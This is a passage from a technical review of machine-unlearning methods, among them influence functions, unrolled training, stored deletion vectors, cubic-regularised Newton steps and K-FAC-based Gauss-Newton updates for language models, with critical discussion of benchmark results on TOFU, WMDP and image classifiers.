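But keeping the old predictions also keeps whatever the deleted example contributed to them. In the model with two weights, g is zero and the response function changes nothing, so the model still predicts the deleted label, 3, whereas the retrained model predicts 1. The same happens in any model trained with squared error that fits the deleted example perfectly. Certified removal compares the updated model with one trained without the example, and a close match with the response function doesn't show that those two models are similar. The tests therefore support using the influence function to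 rank examples, but not to delete them from networks.

Fan, Liang and colleagues (2025) use it in this limited way in *IMU*. Their method deletes by gradient ascent, changing the parameters to raise the loss on the forget set. Influence scores only set the weight of each deleted example, giving the most weight to those that most help the model fit the forget set. They regard influence estimates for whole networks as unreliable and compute the scores for the last layer alone, where the loss is convex. They report that, for the same degree of forgetting, weighting by these scores left the model's usefulness 30% higher on average than equal weighting did. This is evidence that the ranking is useful, but not that the resulting model resembles a retrained one.

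### Following the training path

Another way to deal with unfinished training is to give up the minimum as a reference point and estimate how the example affected each training step. This is called unrolled differentiation. Suppose training takes T steps, and step t uses a batch of B examples with learning rate ηₜ. If the deleted example is in the batch, its gradient gₜ moves the parameters by −(ηₜ/B)gₜ, so removing it would change them by +(ηₜ/B)gₜ. Later steps alter this change. To first order, each one multiplies it by I − ηH, where H is the average Hessian over that step's batch. The estimated total effect of removal is

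Σₜ (ηₜ/B) (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − ηₜ₊₁Hₜ₊₁) gₜ

with the sum over the steps that used the example. Nothing in this formula requires an inverse, a minimum or a convex loss. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) gives the same reason for using unrolling on models that haven't converged, and adds that it can also capture the effect of the order of the batches.

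However, the unrolled estimate is still linear in the example's weight. In the earlier case where training on the three points stopped at 3.01, retraining for the same time without (2,8) gives 0.95. Unrolling predicts 2.17 and the influence function predicts 2.35. Unrolling therefore corrects only a small part of the influence function's error for a point with such high leverage.

Exact unrolling also needs the parameters from every step, and Bae and colleagues (2024) know of no use on a model with more than 300,000 parameters. Their approximation, called Source, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. The sum then has a simple form. In a direction where the average loss has curvature σ, K steps at learning rate η multiply the gradient by

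(1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ

instead of the influence function's 1/σ. For 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, this gives:

| Curvature σ | Influence function, 1/σ | One segment of training | Influence function with damping 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.95 | 9.9 |

Both formulas agree in directions of high curvature, where training has had time to converge. Training barely moves the parameters in directions of low curvature, and the undamped influence function greatly overstates the change there. Damping of 1/(ηK) has nearly the same effect as the limited training time, so a developer can calculate a sensible damping value instead of searching for one.

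Segments also let us study data from an early stage of training, such as pretraining. A later segment of K steps multiplies the effect of the early data by e^(−ηKσ), so it largely erases the effect in high-curvature directions and preserves it in low-curvature ones. The influence function can't separate the stages because it uses only the final model.

Bae and colleagues tested Source on models with up to 120 million parameters. They trained each model on 100 random subsets of the data, averaged the results over 5 to 100 seeds per subset, and measured how well each method ranked the subsets by their effect on a prediction. With six saved checkpoints from one training run, Source ranked the subsets better than the influence function and three other methods did. Its advantage was clearer for networks trained for only three passes and for networks trained on two datasets in sequence. When single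 examples were removed, every method's correlation dropped sharply, probably because retraining is noisy.

The comparison may overstate the benefit of segments. The influence function in these tests used a damping of only 10⁻⁸, while Source automatically limits the step in low-curvature directions. Source with a single segment is close to a well-damped influence function, and it also did well. More segments usually improved the result. With six checkpoints, Source takes about six times as much computation as the influence function.

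### One stored vector per training example

The unrolled sum is a change in parameters, so it can also be added to the trained model as a deletion update. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, compute this vector for every training example in advance. When a deletion request arrives, they add the example's vector to the parameters and then add noise. To delete several examples, they add the sum of those examples' vectors.

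Computing a vector takes one Hessian-vector product for each later training step, so the method never forms or inverts the Hessian. For all n examples this takes on the order of n²d operations, and storing the vectors takes nd numbers. The Hessian has d² entries, so the vectors need less space if the model has more parameters than training examples. They are still impractical for large models, because with a million examples and a billion parameters they would fill about four petabytes at four bytes per number.

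Qiao and colleagues tested the method on digits with a strongly penalised logistic regression of 7,850 parameters and a convolutional network of 21,840. They deleted 20% of the training data, one example at a time, and compared the stored vectors with the Newton step and the influence function:

| Model | Method | Time for all deletions | Preparation | Storage | Accuracy below retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
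| Logistic regression | Newton step | 509 s | 2,550 s | 0.23 GB | 1.5 points |
| Logistic regression | influence function | 23 s | 2,550 s | 0.23 GB | 1.5 points |
| Logistic regression | stored vectors | 0.007 s | 220 s | 0.03 GB | 0.25 points |
| Convolutional network | Newton step | 5,810 s | 29,100 s | 1.78 GB | 10.25 points |
| Convolutional network | influence function | 191 s | 29,100 s | 1.78 GB | 11 points |
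| Convolutional network | stored vectors | 0.03 s | 534 s | 0.08 GB | 2.25 points |

Retraining the network after every request would have taken about 690 seconds in total, not much longer than the 534 seconds of preparation, so the main benefit is the immediate response. The storage figures also imply a training set of only about 1,000 images.

In a separate test without noise, they removed 30% of the data and compared the updated parameters with those of a retrained model. For logistic regression, the distance between them was 0.210 with the stored vectors and 0.247 with each of the other two methods. For the network, the stored vectors predicted changes in the loss on the deleted images that had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes, while the other two methods' predictions were far off. The retrained models used the same starting weights and batch order, so the tests don't measure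 how close the update comes to a model retrained with a different seed.

The accuracy figures for the network come with almost no privacy guarantee. Qiao and colleagues set ε to 100 and δ to 0.1, which allows the probabilities of a result with and without the deleted data to differ by a factor of about 10⁴³. For logistic regression they set ε to 1, which gives a meaningful guarantee.

Their proof doesn't require a convex loss, but its error bound is of little use without one. The bound is proportional to ρ^T, where T is the number of training steps and ρ is the largest factor by which one step can stretch a small difference in parameters. If the curvature is positive in every direction and the learning rate is small enough, ρ is below 1. In a direction of negative curvature, each step enlarges the difference, so ρ is above 1 and the bound grows exponentially with T.

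The stored vectors are themselves a privacy risk, because each one is computed from the gradients of the example it is used to remove. Qiao and colleagues suggest that each user keep the vector for their own data and send it back with the deletion request.

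## Why the Newton step becomes too large in trained neural networks

A Newton step divides the gradient by the curvature, so it can become very large in the many directions where a trained network has almost no curvature. In *How to Cure Newton for Unlearning Neural Networks?*, Bui, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that Newton updates meant to remove training images left a small classifier no better than guessing, and they proposed a way to keep the step short.

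### Flat and negative directions

A convolutional network with 20,728 parameters was trained on FashionMNIST, a set of 60,000 small grey images of clothing in ten classes. Many eigenvalues of its Hessian were zero or close to zero by the end, and the number of zeros had grown during training. The eigenvalues of Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, also clustered around zero after fine-tuning, and some were negative. These eigenvalues were estimated from batches of only eight examples, so the full training set may have less negative curvature. In *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026), the largest Hessian eigenvalue of a small language model trained on Shakespeare was about 217, while most of the others were near zero.

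A shortage of data doesn't explain the flat directions. With ten outputs, the 60,000 images could give the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian far more than 20,728 nonzero eigenvalues. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) makes the more general point that the cluster of eigenvalues near zero persists when examples far outnumber parameters.

*Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) attributes near-zero eigenvalues to changes in different layers that cancel each other. If a model multiplies its input by a and then by b, doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged. In a network of purely linear layers, each layer can reverse any rotation or stretching in the one before it, so the loss has many exactly flat directions. ReLU units break most of these symmetries, but only weakly, which leaves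 small positive eigenvalues. For a network with 410,880 parameters trained on CIFAR-10 with rescaled inputs, the explanation predicted 900 directions of high curvature. The measured eigenvectors largely matched this prediction, apart from nine additional outliers, and nearly all the other directions were close to flat.

Deleting data can give a flat direction negative curvature. If we fit y = abx instead of y = θx to the same points, (1,1), (1,2) and (2,8), training gives ab = 19/6. When a and b are equal, the Hessian has eigenvalues 38 and 0. Without (2,8), the eigenvalues at the same parameters are 16 and −3.3. The model's predictions are too high for the retained points, so raising either a or b and lowering the other by the same amount reduces the retained loss by reducing their product.

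### How one small eigenvalue dominates the step

Let u₁, …, u_d be the eigenvectors of H_r, each of length 1, with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d. Write cᵢ = uᵢᵀg for the component of the gradient along uᵢ. With damping γ, inverting the matrix divides each component by λᵢ + γ:

(H_r + γI)⁻¹g = Σ cᵢuᵢ / (λᵢ + γ)

The eigenvectors are perpendicular to one another, so by Pythagoras the squared length of the step is

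Σ cᵢ² / (λᵢ + γ)²

Here are the steps for three invented directions:

| Eigenvalue | Gradient component | Step, γ = 0 | Step, γ = 0.001 | Step, γ = 1 | Step, γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.0099 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 91 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Total length | 10.05 | 1,000 | 91 | 0.52 | 0.051 |

The third direction contains 0.01% of the gradient's squared length but nearly all of the undamped step's.

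The pseudo-inverse, a standard substitute for an inverse that doesn't exist, ignores directions whose eigenvalue is exactly zero and treats the others as usual. It leaves the step of 1,000 unchanged, because the eigenvalue of 0.0001 is not zero. Ignoring every eigenvalue below some cutoff would help, but the developer then has to choose the cutoff. Hong and colleagues used this approach in their small networks.

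Light damping shortens the step to 91, which is still far too long. If an eigenvalue is negative, light damping can lengthen the step. With an eigenvalue of −0.0011 and a gradient component of 0.1, the undamped step is −91. Damping of 0.001 brings the denominator closer to zero, to −0.0001, and the step becomes −1,000. The damping therefore has to exceed the size of the most negative eigenvalue by some margin.

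With too much damping, the update removes little of the training example's influence. At γ = 100, the step in the middle direction is only 1% of the Newton step. With still more damping, the whole update becomes a short gradient step.

A long step along a flat direction can do harm when the loss does not stay flat in that direction. Suppose a model outputs abx, with a = b = 1, and the correct output for x = 1 is 1. Raising a and lowering b by 0.1 gives an output of 0.99. The same change by 1 gives 0, and by 10 gives −99. The quadratic approximation behind the Newton step predicts no change in the loss in any of these cases.

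Unfinished training also enlarges the step, because Bui and colleagues use the actual gradient of the retained loss instead of −g. The learning rates add up to about 40 over the whole training of the clothing network, which shrinks the gradient by only about 4% in a direction where the average loss has a curvature of 0.001. A Newton step then does the remaining training all at once, even if the developer deletes nothing.

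Penalised convex models avoid this difficulty because the penalty limits the length of the step. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (Shang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) proves that such models need at most three Newton steps per deletion, even when a long series of requests removes a fixed share of the data. One step is enough if the developer keeps a noise-free copy and certifies each published model separately. It takes two steps if the developer either certifies the whole series or keeps only the noisy published model, and three if the developer does both.

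### The test on clothing images

Bui and colleagues removed either a random 80% of the images or one whole class. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, and the length of the update for removing a class. The last two rows show their method, cubic regularisation, which limits the length of the step.

| Model | Forget set, 80% removed | Retained set, 80% removed | Forget set, class removed | Retained set, class removed | Length of update |
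|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.9 | 88.9 | 86.0 | 89.9 | – |
| Retrained | 85.4 | 87.4 | 0 | 91.2 | – |
| Newton, pseudo-inverse | 9.7 | 9.8 | 1.4 | 8.9 | 3,709 |
| Newton, damping 0.001 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 839 |
| Cubic, exact | 86.1 | 86.4 | 1.4 | 88.7 | 0.36 |
| Cubic, stochastic | 85.9 | 86.3 | 0.1 | 90.9 | 0.38 |

With ten classes, guessing gives about 10% accuracy. After the two Newton updates, the network fails on the retained classes too, so its low accuracy on the deleted class is not evidence of successful removal. An update of length 839 typically changes each parameter by 5.8, while one of length 0.36 typically changes it by 0.0025.

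Removing a class tests the cubic method better than removing a random 80% of the images. For the random 80%, the original network was already within 3.5 points of the retrained one, so a close match is weak evidence that the deleted images no longer affect the parameters. Bui and colleagues chose such a large set to make the differences visible. With a typical deletion request, which is much smaller, the part of the Newton step that comes from the deleted examples would shrink with g, but the part that comes from unfinished training would not.

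### Damping that depends on the step's own length

Cubic regularisation, which Nesterov and Polyak introduced in 2006 for general optimisation, accounts for changes in the curvature along the step. Suppose the retained Hessian changes by at most M‖δ‖ when the parameters move by δ. At a distance t along the move, the curvature is then at most Mt higher than at the start. Integrating this extra curvature twice gives an upper bound on the loss:

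L_r(θ̂ + δ) ≤ L_r(θ̂) − gᵀδ + ½ δᵀH_r δ + (M/6)‖δ‖³

The method minimises this bound instead of the quadratic approximation. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(H_r + (M/2)‖δ‖ I) δ = g

This is a damped Newton step whose damping is M/2 times the step's length. Because the damping depends on the step δ itself, the algorithm must search for the damping value γ at which the step has length 2γ/M. Increasing γ shortens the step and raises 2γ/M, so the two are normally equal at only one value of γ. For the invented directions in the table, with M = 2, that value is 0.64, and the step shrinks from 1,000 to 0.64. The search starts with γ just above the absolute value of the most negative eigenvalue, which keeps every denominator positive.

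The damping thus adapts to each request, an advantage that Bui, Lu and colleagues (2024) stress in an earlier version of the paper, *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks*. But the developer must now choose M, whose true value is unknown and may not be finite for a network with ReLU units. Bui and colleagues used 5 for the clothing images, 50 for CIFAR-10 and 400 for the language-model test described below. Results changed little across the values they tried on the clothing network. However, they estimate that the upper bound requires M of about 70 there, so the main test with M = 5 probably lacked the guarantee.

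The formula also shows how weak the baseline's damping was. Bui and colleagues average the loss instead of summing it, so their damping of 0.001 corresponds to 54 on the summed loss over 54,000 retained images. On their scale, M = 5 and a step of 0.36 imply a damping of 0.9, which is 900 times the baseline's. An ordinary damped Newton step with γ = 0.9 would be identical. The test therefore shows that a damping of 0.001 is far too weak for this network, but not that cubic regularisation works better than well-chosen damping.

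Intermediate values would have made a fairer comparison. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) describes 0.01 as a common value, and the earlier rule of one over the summed learning rates gives 1/40, or 0.025. A trust region could instead cap the step's length directly. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses one for certified unlearning. If a step fails an acceptance test, the method rejects it and tries again with a smaller cap.

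With a large enough M, repeated cubic steps provably reach a point where the gradient of the retained loss is small and no direction has strongly negative curvature. This point may still be far from the retrained model. The original network may already meet both conditions, as in the earlier two-weight model that fits every example exactly and keeps the deleted label. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that a low retained loss is necessary but not sufficient for matching retraining. They found that adding a small gradient term that raises the loss on the forget set helped the model leave the original solution.

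### Replacing the exact step with short training runs

The exact method needs the full Hessian, which has 430 million entries even for the clothing network. One request took 6,355 seconds, compared with 61 for retraining. Searching for the damping added little to this time, since Newton's method with fixed damping took 6,229 seconds.

The stochastic version ran in 36 seconds without forming the Hessian. In each round, it draws one batch of retained images to estimate the gradient and another to estimate the curvature, then takes a few gradient-descent steps on the cubic approximation. Each of these steps needs one Hessian-vector product. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, computed such products for language models with up to 100 billion parameters. Each product took about as long as two gradient computations, so model size alone does not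 rule the method out.

On the clothing images, Bui and colleagues ran 20 rounds of five steps each, at a learning rate of 0.01. As with the segments of training in Source, each kind of step multiplies the gradient component in a given direction by a factor that depends on the curvature. Without the cubic term, the factors are:

| Curvature of the average loss | Newton step | Five steps at 0.01 | Plain gradient step of 0.05 |
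|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.041 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.049 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.05 |

Five steps do almost the same as ordinary gradient descent, except where the curvature is high. Stopping early keeps the steps short, and the cubic term adds little. When the gradient is large, the algorithm moves in the direction of steepest descent and uses the cubic approximation only to set the distance. In both cases, the stochastic version is more like training briefly further on the retained set than taking a Newton step.

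After five passes of ordinary gradient descent on the retained set, the network was still 84.7% accurate on the deleted class, compared with 0.1% after the stochastic version. The added forget-set term may explain much of this difference. Running both methods with and without that term would show how much the curvature contributes.

### Larger models

Only the stochastic version was practical for larger networks. Bui and colleagues used it to remove a CIFAR-10 class from ResNet18 and a tenth of the TOFU data, which consists of questions and answers about invented authors, from a fine-tuned Llama-2. Each removal took five rounds. For Llama-2, they trained only 2.1 million added parameters. The table's TOFU results are ROUGE scores, which measure how much of the reference answer's wording the model reproduces. SCRUB, a rival method, trains the network so that its outputs differ from the original's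 on the forget set and match them on the retained set.

| Model | CIFAR-10 forget accuracy | CIFAR-10 retained accuracy | TOFU forget score | TOFU retained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.4% | 90.2% | 0.625 | 0.587 |
| Retrained | 0% | 91.2% | 0.390 | 0.573 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 90.7% | 0.539 | 0.542 |
| Cubic, stochastic | 2.3% | 90.3% | 0.455 | 0.484 |

On CIFAR-10, the cubic method came about as close to retraining as SCRUB did. It took 42 seconds, compared with 72 for SCRUB and 125 for retraining. On TOFU, it made 72% of the required change in the forget score but lowered the retained score by more than SCRUB did. It took 340 seconds, compared with 179 for SCRUB and 901 for retraining. The method saved the most time when removing news articles from Llama-2, which took 85 seconds instead of 4,792.

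The cubic update looks less effective under a privacy attack on the TOFU models. The attack ranks texts by how likely they are to come from the training data, and its score is the chance, in percent, that a deleted text ranks above an unseen one. It scored 99.9 after the cubic update and 87.8 after retraining. Bui and colleagues attribute the high scores to differences between the deleted and unseen texts. But when they repeated the test with unseen texts of the same kind, the updated model still scored 97.5, compared with 99.0 for the original and 63.7 for the retrained model. The update had changed the answers but left the deleted texts almost as easy to identify as before.

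They also ran one test that fine-tuned all 7 billion parameters. On a combined measure of closeness to retraining, where 1 is a perfect match, the cubic method scored 0.60. The original model, with nothing removed, scored 0.67, higher than every removal method they tried.

### What a Gauss-Newton matrix would change

Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix removes the negative eigenvalues but keeps the near-zero ones. In the example with y = abx, the retained Hessian's eigenvalues of 16 and −3.3 become 12.7 and 0. Kühn and Rosenow point out that the Gauss-Newton curvature is zero along any change in the weights that leaves every output the same, whether or not training has converged. If the outputs barely change, the curvature is close to zero. Arjevani finds that the eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton matrix cluster near zero, as those of the Hessian do.

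The exact zeros cause no trouble if the update uses the actual retained gradient. That gradient is a weighted sum of the retained outputs' gradients, so it has no component in a direction where none of those outputs changes. The small positive eigenvalues are still a problem. With squared error, let e be the vector of the model's errors on the retained examples. The gradient's component along an eigenvector is at most ‖e‖√λ, so the undamped step in that direction is at most

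‖e‖ / √λ

The Hessian has no such limit, because its two parts can cancel and leave a tiny eigenvalue in a direction where the gradient is large. The Gauss-Newton step also needs damping, because at λ = 0.0001 it can be 100 times as long as the error vector.

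## Gauss-Newton steps for unlearning in language models

A Gauss-Newton step requires solving a linear system whose matrix, for a language model, is far too large to store. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) replace this matrix with a compact approximation, K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature). They call their method K-FADE (K-FAC for Distribution Erasure) and test it on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

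### One direction for two goals

K-FADE is meant for two goals. One is to approximate retraining without the forget set. Replacing the retained Hessian in the Newton step with G_r, the Gauss-Newton matrix over the retained set, gives

θ̂ + G_r⁻¹g

The other goal, which McKinney and colleagues call output suppression, is to make unwanted outputs less likely, whatever training data caused them. The developer collects a forget set of texts that the model should no longer produce and a retained set of texts on which its predictions should stay the same. Neither set has to come from the training data.

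A small parameter change δ raises the loss on the forget set by about gᵀδ. It also changes the predictions on the retained set by a KL divergence of about ½ δᵀG_rδ, because G_r equals the Fisher information matrix for a language model's loss. For a fixed divergence, the forget loss rises most when G_rδ is proportional to g, so the best δ is proportional to G_r⁻¹g.

Both goals therefore call for a step in the same direction, but its length can differ. Approximating retraining fixes the length, while a developer who wants suppression can increase it until the model's predictions on the retained data change too much.

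The distance matters because retraining may not remove the unwanted knowledge. *Under the Influence* compared a language model trained on Wikipedia with one trained on the same text without the sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as a city and its country. The second model's training text also left out sentences that mention only one part if that name was rare. The first model got about 660 of the 3,221 tested facts right, and the second still got about 60% of those right. Removing those facts too would require moving the model beyond the retrained one.

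### Why the curvature comes from the retained set alone

Curvature from the forget set would penalise changes to the very predictions that the update is supposed to change. Suppose the forget gradient has a component of 1 along each of two directions, A and B. The retained curvature is 1 along A and 9 along B, and the forget set's curvature is 9 along A and 1 along B. Scaling both updates to raise the forget loss by 1, to first order, gives:

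| Curvature used | Move along A | Move along B | Divergence on the retained set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained set only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Both sets | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

With both sets, the total curvature is 10 in each direction, so the update scales all directions equally and disturbs the retained predictions almost three times as much.

The choice of data for computing the curvature also matters for retraining, because it determines whether the update is a Newton step or an influence-function update. McKinney and colleagues derive the update with curvature over all the data, which gives the influence-function version, but K-FADE computes the curvature over only the retained set. They cite Guo and colleagues for this choice, and in their own tests, including the forget set generally made the updates change more of the outputs that should have stayed the same.

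### From one huge matrix to two small ones

K-FAC first ignores interactions between different weight matrices. This leaves one block of G_r for each matrix, but a single block is still far too large.

Consider a layer that multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W to produce s = Wa. Let e be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to s, for a next word drawn from the model's own predictions. Drawing the word this way gives the Fisher information matrix rather than the empirical Fisher. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to the weight Wᵢⱼ is eᵢaⱼ, so the entry of the block for two weights Wᵢⱼ and Wₖₗ is

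E[eᵢeₖ · aⱼaₗ]

K-FAC then assumes that the inputs and the gradients are independent, which lets it average them separately:

E[eᵢeₖ] · E[aⱼaₗ] = Sᵢₖ · Aⱼₗ

The matrix A records how the layer's inputs vary together, and S does the same for the gradients at its outputs. The approximate block contains every product of an entry of S and an entry of A, an arrangement known as a Kronecker product. Its inverse is the Kronecker product of the two inverses. If V is the forget gradient for this layer, arranged in the same shape as W, the undamped step is simply

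S⁻¹ V A⁻¹

In Llama-2-7B, one of the models in the tests, each feed-forward layer has a matrix that turns 4,096 inputs into 11,008 outputs. The storage needed for this one matrix is:

| Stored object | Numbers to store |
|---|---|
| The weights themselves | 45 million |
| Diagonal of the block | 45 million |
| Exact block | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| A and S | 17 million + 121 million |

At four bytes per number, the exact block would take about 8 petabytes, while A and S take 0.55 gigabytes. K-FADE changes only the two matrices in each feed-forward layer that expand and shrink the vector. Llama-2-7B has 64 such matrices, so all the factors take about 35 gigabytes. McKinney and colleagues fitted them on two GPUs with 80 gigabytes each.

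K-FAC needs about three times as much memory as the diagonal approximation, but it keeps the interactions between weights within each weight matrix. In the spam filter with 100 words that always occur together, a diagonal step changed the score by 100 times the intended amount. K-FAC avoids this error because A includes the correlations between the words.

### Correcting the eigenvalues

K-FAC's independence assumption can be badly wrong for weights that matter only occasionally. Suppose a weight's input is 10 on 1% of the retained words, the gradient at its output is 10 or −10 on those same words, and both are zero elsewhere. The correct Fisher entry is 0.01 × 100 × 100 = 100. K-FAC instead multiplies the average squared input by the average squared gradient, each of which is 1, and gets 1. The step for this weight is then 100 times too long, which may worsen predictions on a rare retained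 topic.

EK-FAC, an extension of K-FAC, corrects part of this error. The eigenvectors of A and S together define a set of directions for the block. K-FAC estimates the curvature along each direction as the product of two eigenvalues, one from A and one from S. EK-FAC instead measures the average squared gradient along each direction, which gives the correct 100 in the example. This requires another pass over the retained data and one more stored number per weight.

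Hong and colleagues point out that the correction changes the curvature assigned to each direction but not the directions themselves. Some interactions are still missing if the block's true eigenvectors don't have the Kronecker form.

### Step length and damping

Write r for the damped solution (G_r + λI)⁻¹g. K-FADE's update is

θ̂ + α · r / √(gᵀr)

where α sets the length of the step. Without damping, the predicted divergence on the retained set is α²/2, whatever the size of the gradient. McKinney and colleagues found that this scaling made a series of steps more stable and that they no longer had to tune each one separately. It also lets a developer change the damping without changing the size of the predicted effect very much.

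However, the scaling discards the step length that approximates retraining. To recover the full Gauss-Newton step, α must equal √(gᵀG_r⁻¹g), which differs between deletion requests. In the three-point model, it is 2.36 for (2,8) and 0.97 for (1,1). K-FADE instead tunes α as a hyperparameter.

Damping matters most in directions that hardly affect the retained predictions. For the pool coefficient in the house-price model, only damping limits the step. A large step is desirable if the direction really affects nothing else. But the curvature comes from a sample, so a direction may look harmless only because the sample contains no text that uses it. For one test, McKinney and colleagues fitted the curvature on 4,000 sequences of 512 tokens (words or word fragments), about 2 million tokens in total.

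K-FADE can also take several steps. It divides the forget set into equal parts, uses one part for each step, and fits the curvature again at the new parameters. For suppression over many steps, McKinney and colleagues replace the usual loss, −log p, with the margin loss

log((1 − p)/p)

where p is the probability of the correct token. The usual loss gives little weight to tokens that the model predicts confidently. At p = 0.99, its derivative with respect to the token's score has size 0.01, while that of the margin loss always has size 1.

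### The test on invented authors

In the 10% test of TOFU, the forget set has 20 questions about each of 20 authors, out of the 200 invented authors the model was fine-tuned on. The benchmark's main score, forget quality, compares the updated model with one fine-tuned on the other 180 authors.

For each question about a deleted author, TOFU calculates the length-adjusted probability that the model assigns to the correct answer and to several similar but wrong answers. The truth ratio is the average for the wrong answers divided by the value for the correct one. A ratio of 0.5 means the correct answer is twice as likely as a typical wrong one. A model that was not trained on data about the author should not favor the correct answer, although some answers are easy to guess.

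The 400 questions give 400 ratios for the updated model and 400 for the retrained one. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two models in the share of ratios below any one threshold. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value near 1 means the test finds no difference, and a tiny value means the models clearly differ.

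McKinney and colleagues took a single K-FAC step on Llama-2-7B. They compared it with SimNPO, which trains the model to make the forget answers less likely, and SOUL, which does so with a diagonal curvature estimate. Utility combines nine measures of what the model should still know. The last two columns are ROUGE scores for the model's wording:

| Model | Forget quality | Utility | Answers about retained authors | Answers about deleted authors |
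|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| SimNPO | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| SOUL | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| K-FADE | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

K-FADE did best on forget quality, but this score is a p-value, which exaggerates the differences. With 400 questions, scores of 0.85, 0.02 and 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ correspond to largest gaps of about 4, 11 and 28 percentage points. When only 5% of the authors were deleted, K-FADE scored 0.87 and SimNPO 0.63. These scores correspond to gaps of about 12 and 15 questions out of 200, so the two methods were about equally close.

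A high score also doesn't mean that the models agree on individual questions. Suppose the retrained model has a truth ratio of 0.5 on half the questions and 1.5 on the rest, and the updated model has the reverse. Both models then have the same distribution of ratios, so forget quality is 1, although they disagree on every question.

After unlearning with SOUL, the model reproduced almost none of the answers' wording, so SOUL's low score does not mean that the model kept them. Unlike a model never trained on the authors, it sometimes replied in Cyrillic characters. K-FADE's replies were more natural but still uneven. When asked for one deleted author's name, the model gave a plausible wrong name, but when asked about the author's genre, it repeated fragments of the name.

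K-FADE did the most harm to the model's answers about the authors it should have kept, which scored 0.52, compared with 0.98 after retraining. Little of this loss shows up in the utility score, which is the harmonic mean of nine measures. Lowering one of them from 0.98 to 0.52 reduces the mean only from 0.61 to about 0.57. SimNPO and SOUL did even worse on the retained authors, but a developer who received a deletion request would be unlikely to accept any of these results.

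The comparison also favours K-FADE because McKinney and colleagues tried a range of step sizes for it and reported the model with the highest product of forget quality and utility, but ran SimNPO and SOUL with default settings. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) warns that baseline scores in this field depend heavily on tuning and that numbers from different papers aren't always comparable. RMU, for example, had done worse than several other methods on TOFU in an earlier paper, but came second when every method received the same tuning.

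Choosing the step size α this way also requires the retrained model, because forget quality compares the updated model with it. A developer who already has the retrained model doesn't need K-FADE, so anyone who needs it must choose α without knowing which value comes closest to retraining.

### Suppressing two topics

WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. McKinney and colleagues used it to test suppression of two topics, biology and cybersecurity, in Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. They took four EK-FAC steps for each topic and changed only the feed-forward weights in layers 3 to 6. The rival methods were ELM, which trains the model to give harmless answers on the topic, and RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activations on it. The next table also gives accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. Output change is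 the average KL divergence per token from the original model's answers to 30,000 ordinary instructions:

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Output change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 0.029 |

All three methods brought accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing and lowered MMLU only slightly. K-FADE changed ordinary answers the least, and its confidence interval doesn't overlap with RMU's. Changing a prediction from 50% to 62% gives a divergence of 0.029, and changing it to about 66% gives 0.053. K-FADE's curvature didn't come from these instructions, so the result is good evidence that the method limits changes beyond the texts used to fit it.

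However, a few answers changed much more than the average. K-FADE turned some answers to ordinary questions about cell biology and genetics into gibberish. RMU did the same for texts about viruses, and ELM made the model worse at working with simple computer programs.

McKinney and colleagues themselves regard near-random accuracy on such benchmarks as a poor measure of unlearning. They recommend checking more carefully how much else in the model changes and how well the unlearning survives further training.

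### Does better curvature give better updates?

McKinney and colleagues tested how much the diagonal approximation matters on Phi-1.5, a smaller language model. They deleted 10% of the TOFU authors with a single step, changed only the curvature matrix between versions, and tried several step sizes for each. Comparing SOUL with K-FADE can't answer this question because the two methods differ in more than their curvature estimates.

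K-FAC and EK-FAC performed similarly, and both reached a given forget quality with much less change to the retained predictions than the diagonal version did. The diagonal version also reached a high forget quality, but with a substantial loss of utility. The test varied the step size but not the damping, which was the same for every version except K-FAC. Better damping might have helped the diagonal version, as it might have helped the Newton baseline in the tests of cubic regularisation.

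The small difference between K-FAC and EK-FAC is surprising, because Hong and colleagues found that the eigenvalue correction clearly improved influence estimates. In their eight-layer network, trained for 1,000 passes over the data, the successive simplifications had these effects:

| Simplification | Share of the curvature error | Share of the lost ranking quality |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton matrix | 0.04% | 5% |
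| Ignoring interactions between layers | 8% | 47% |
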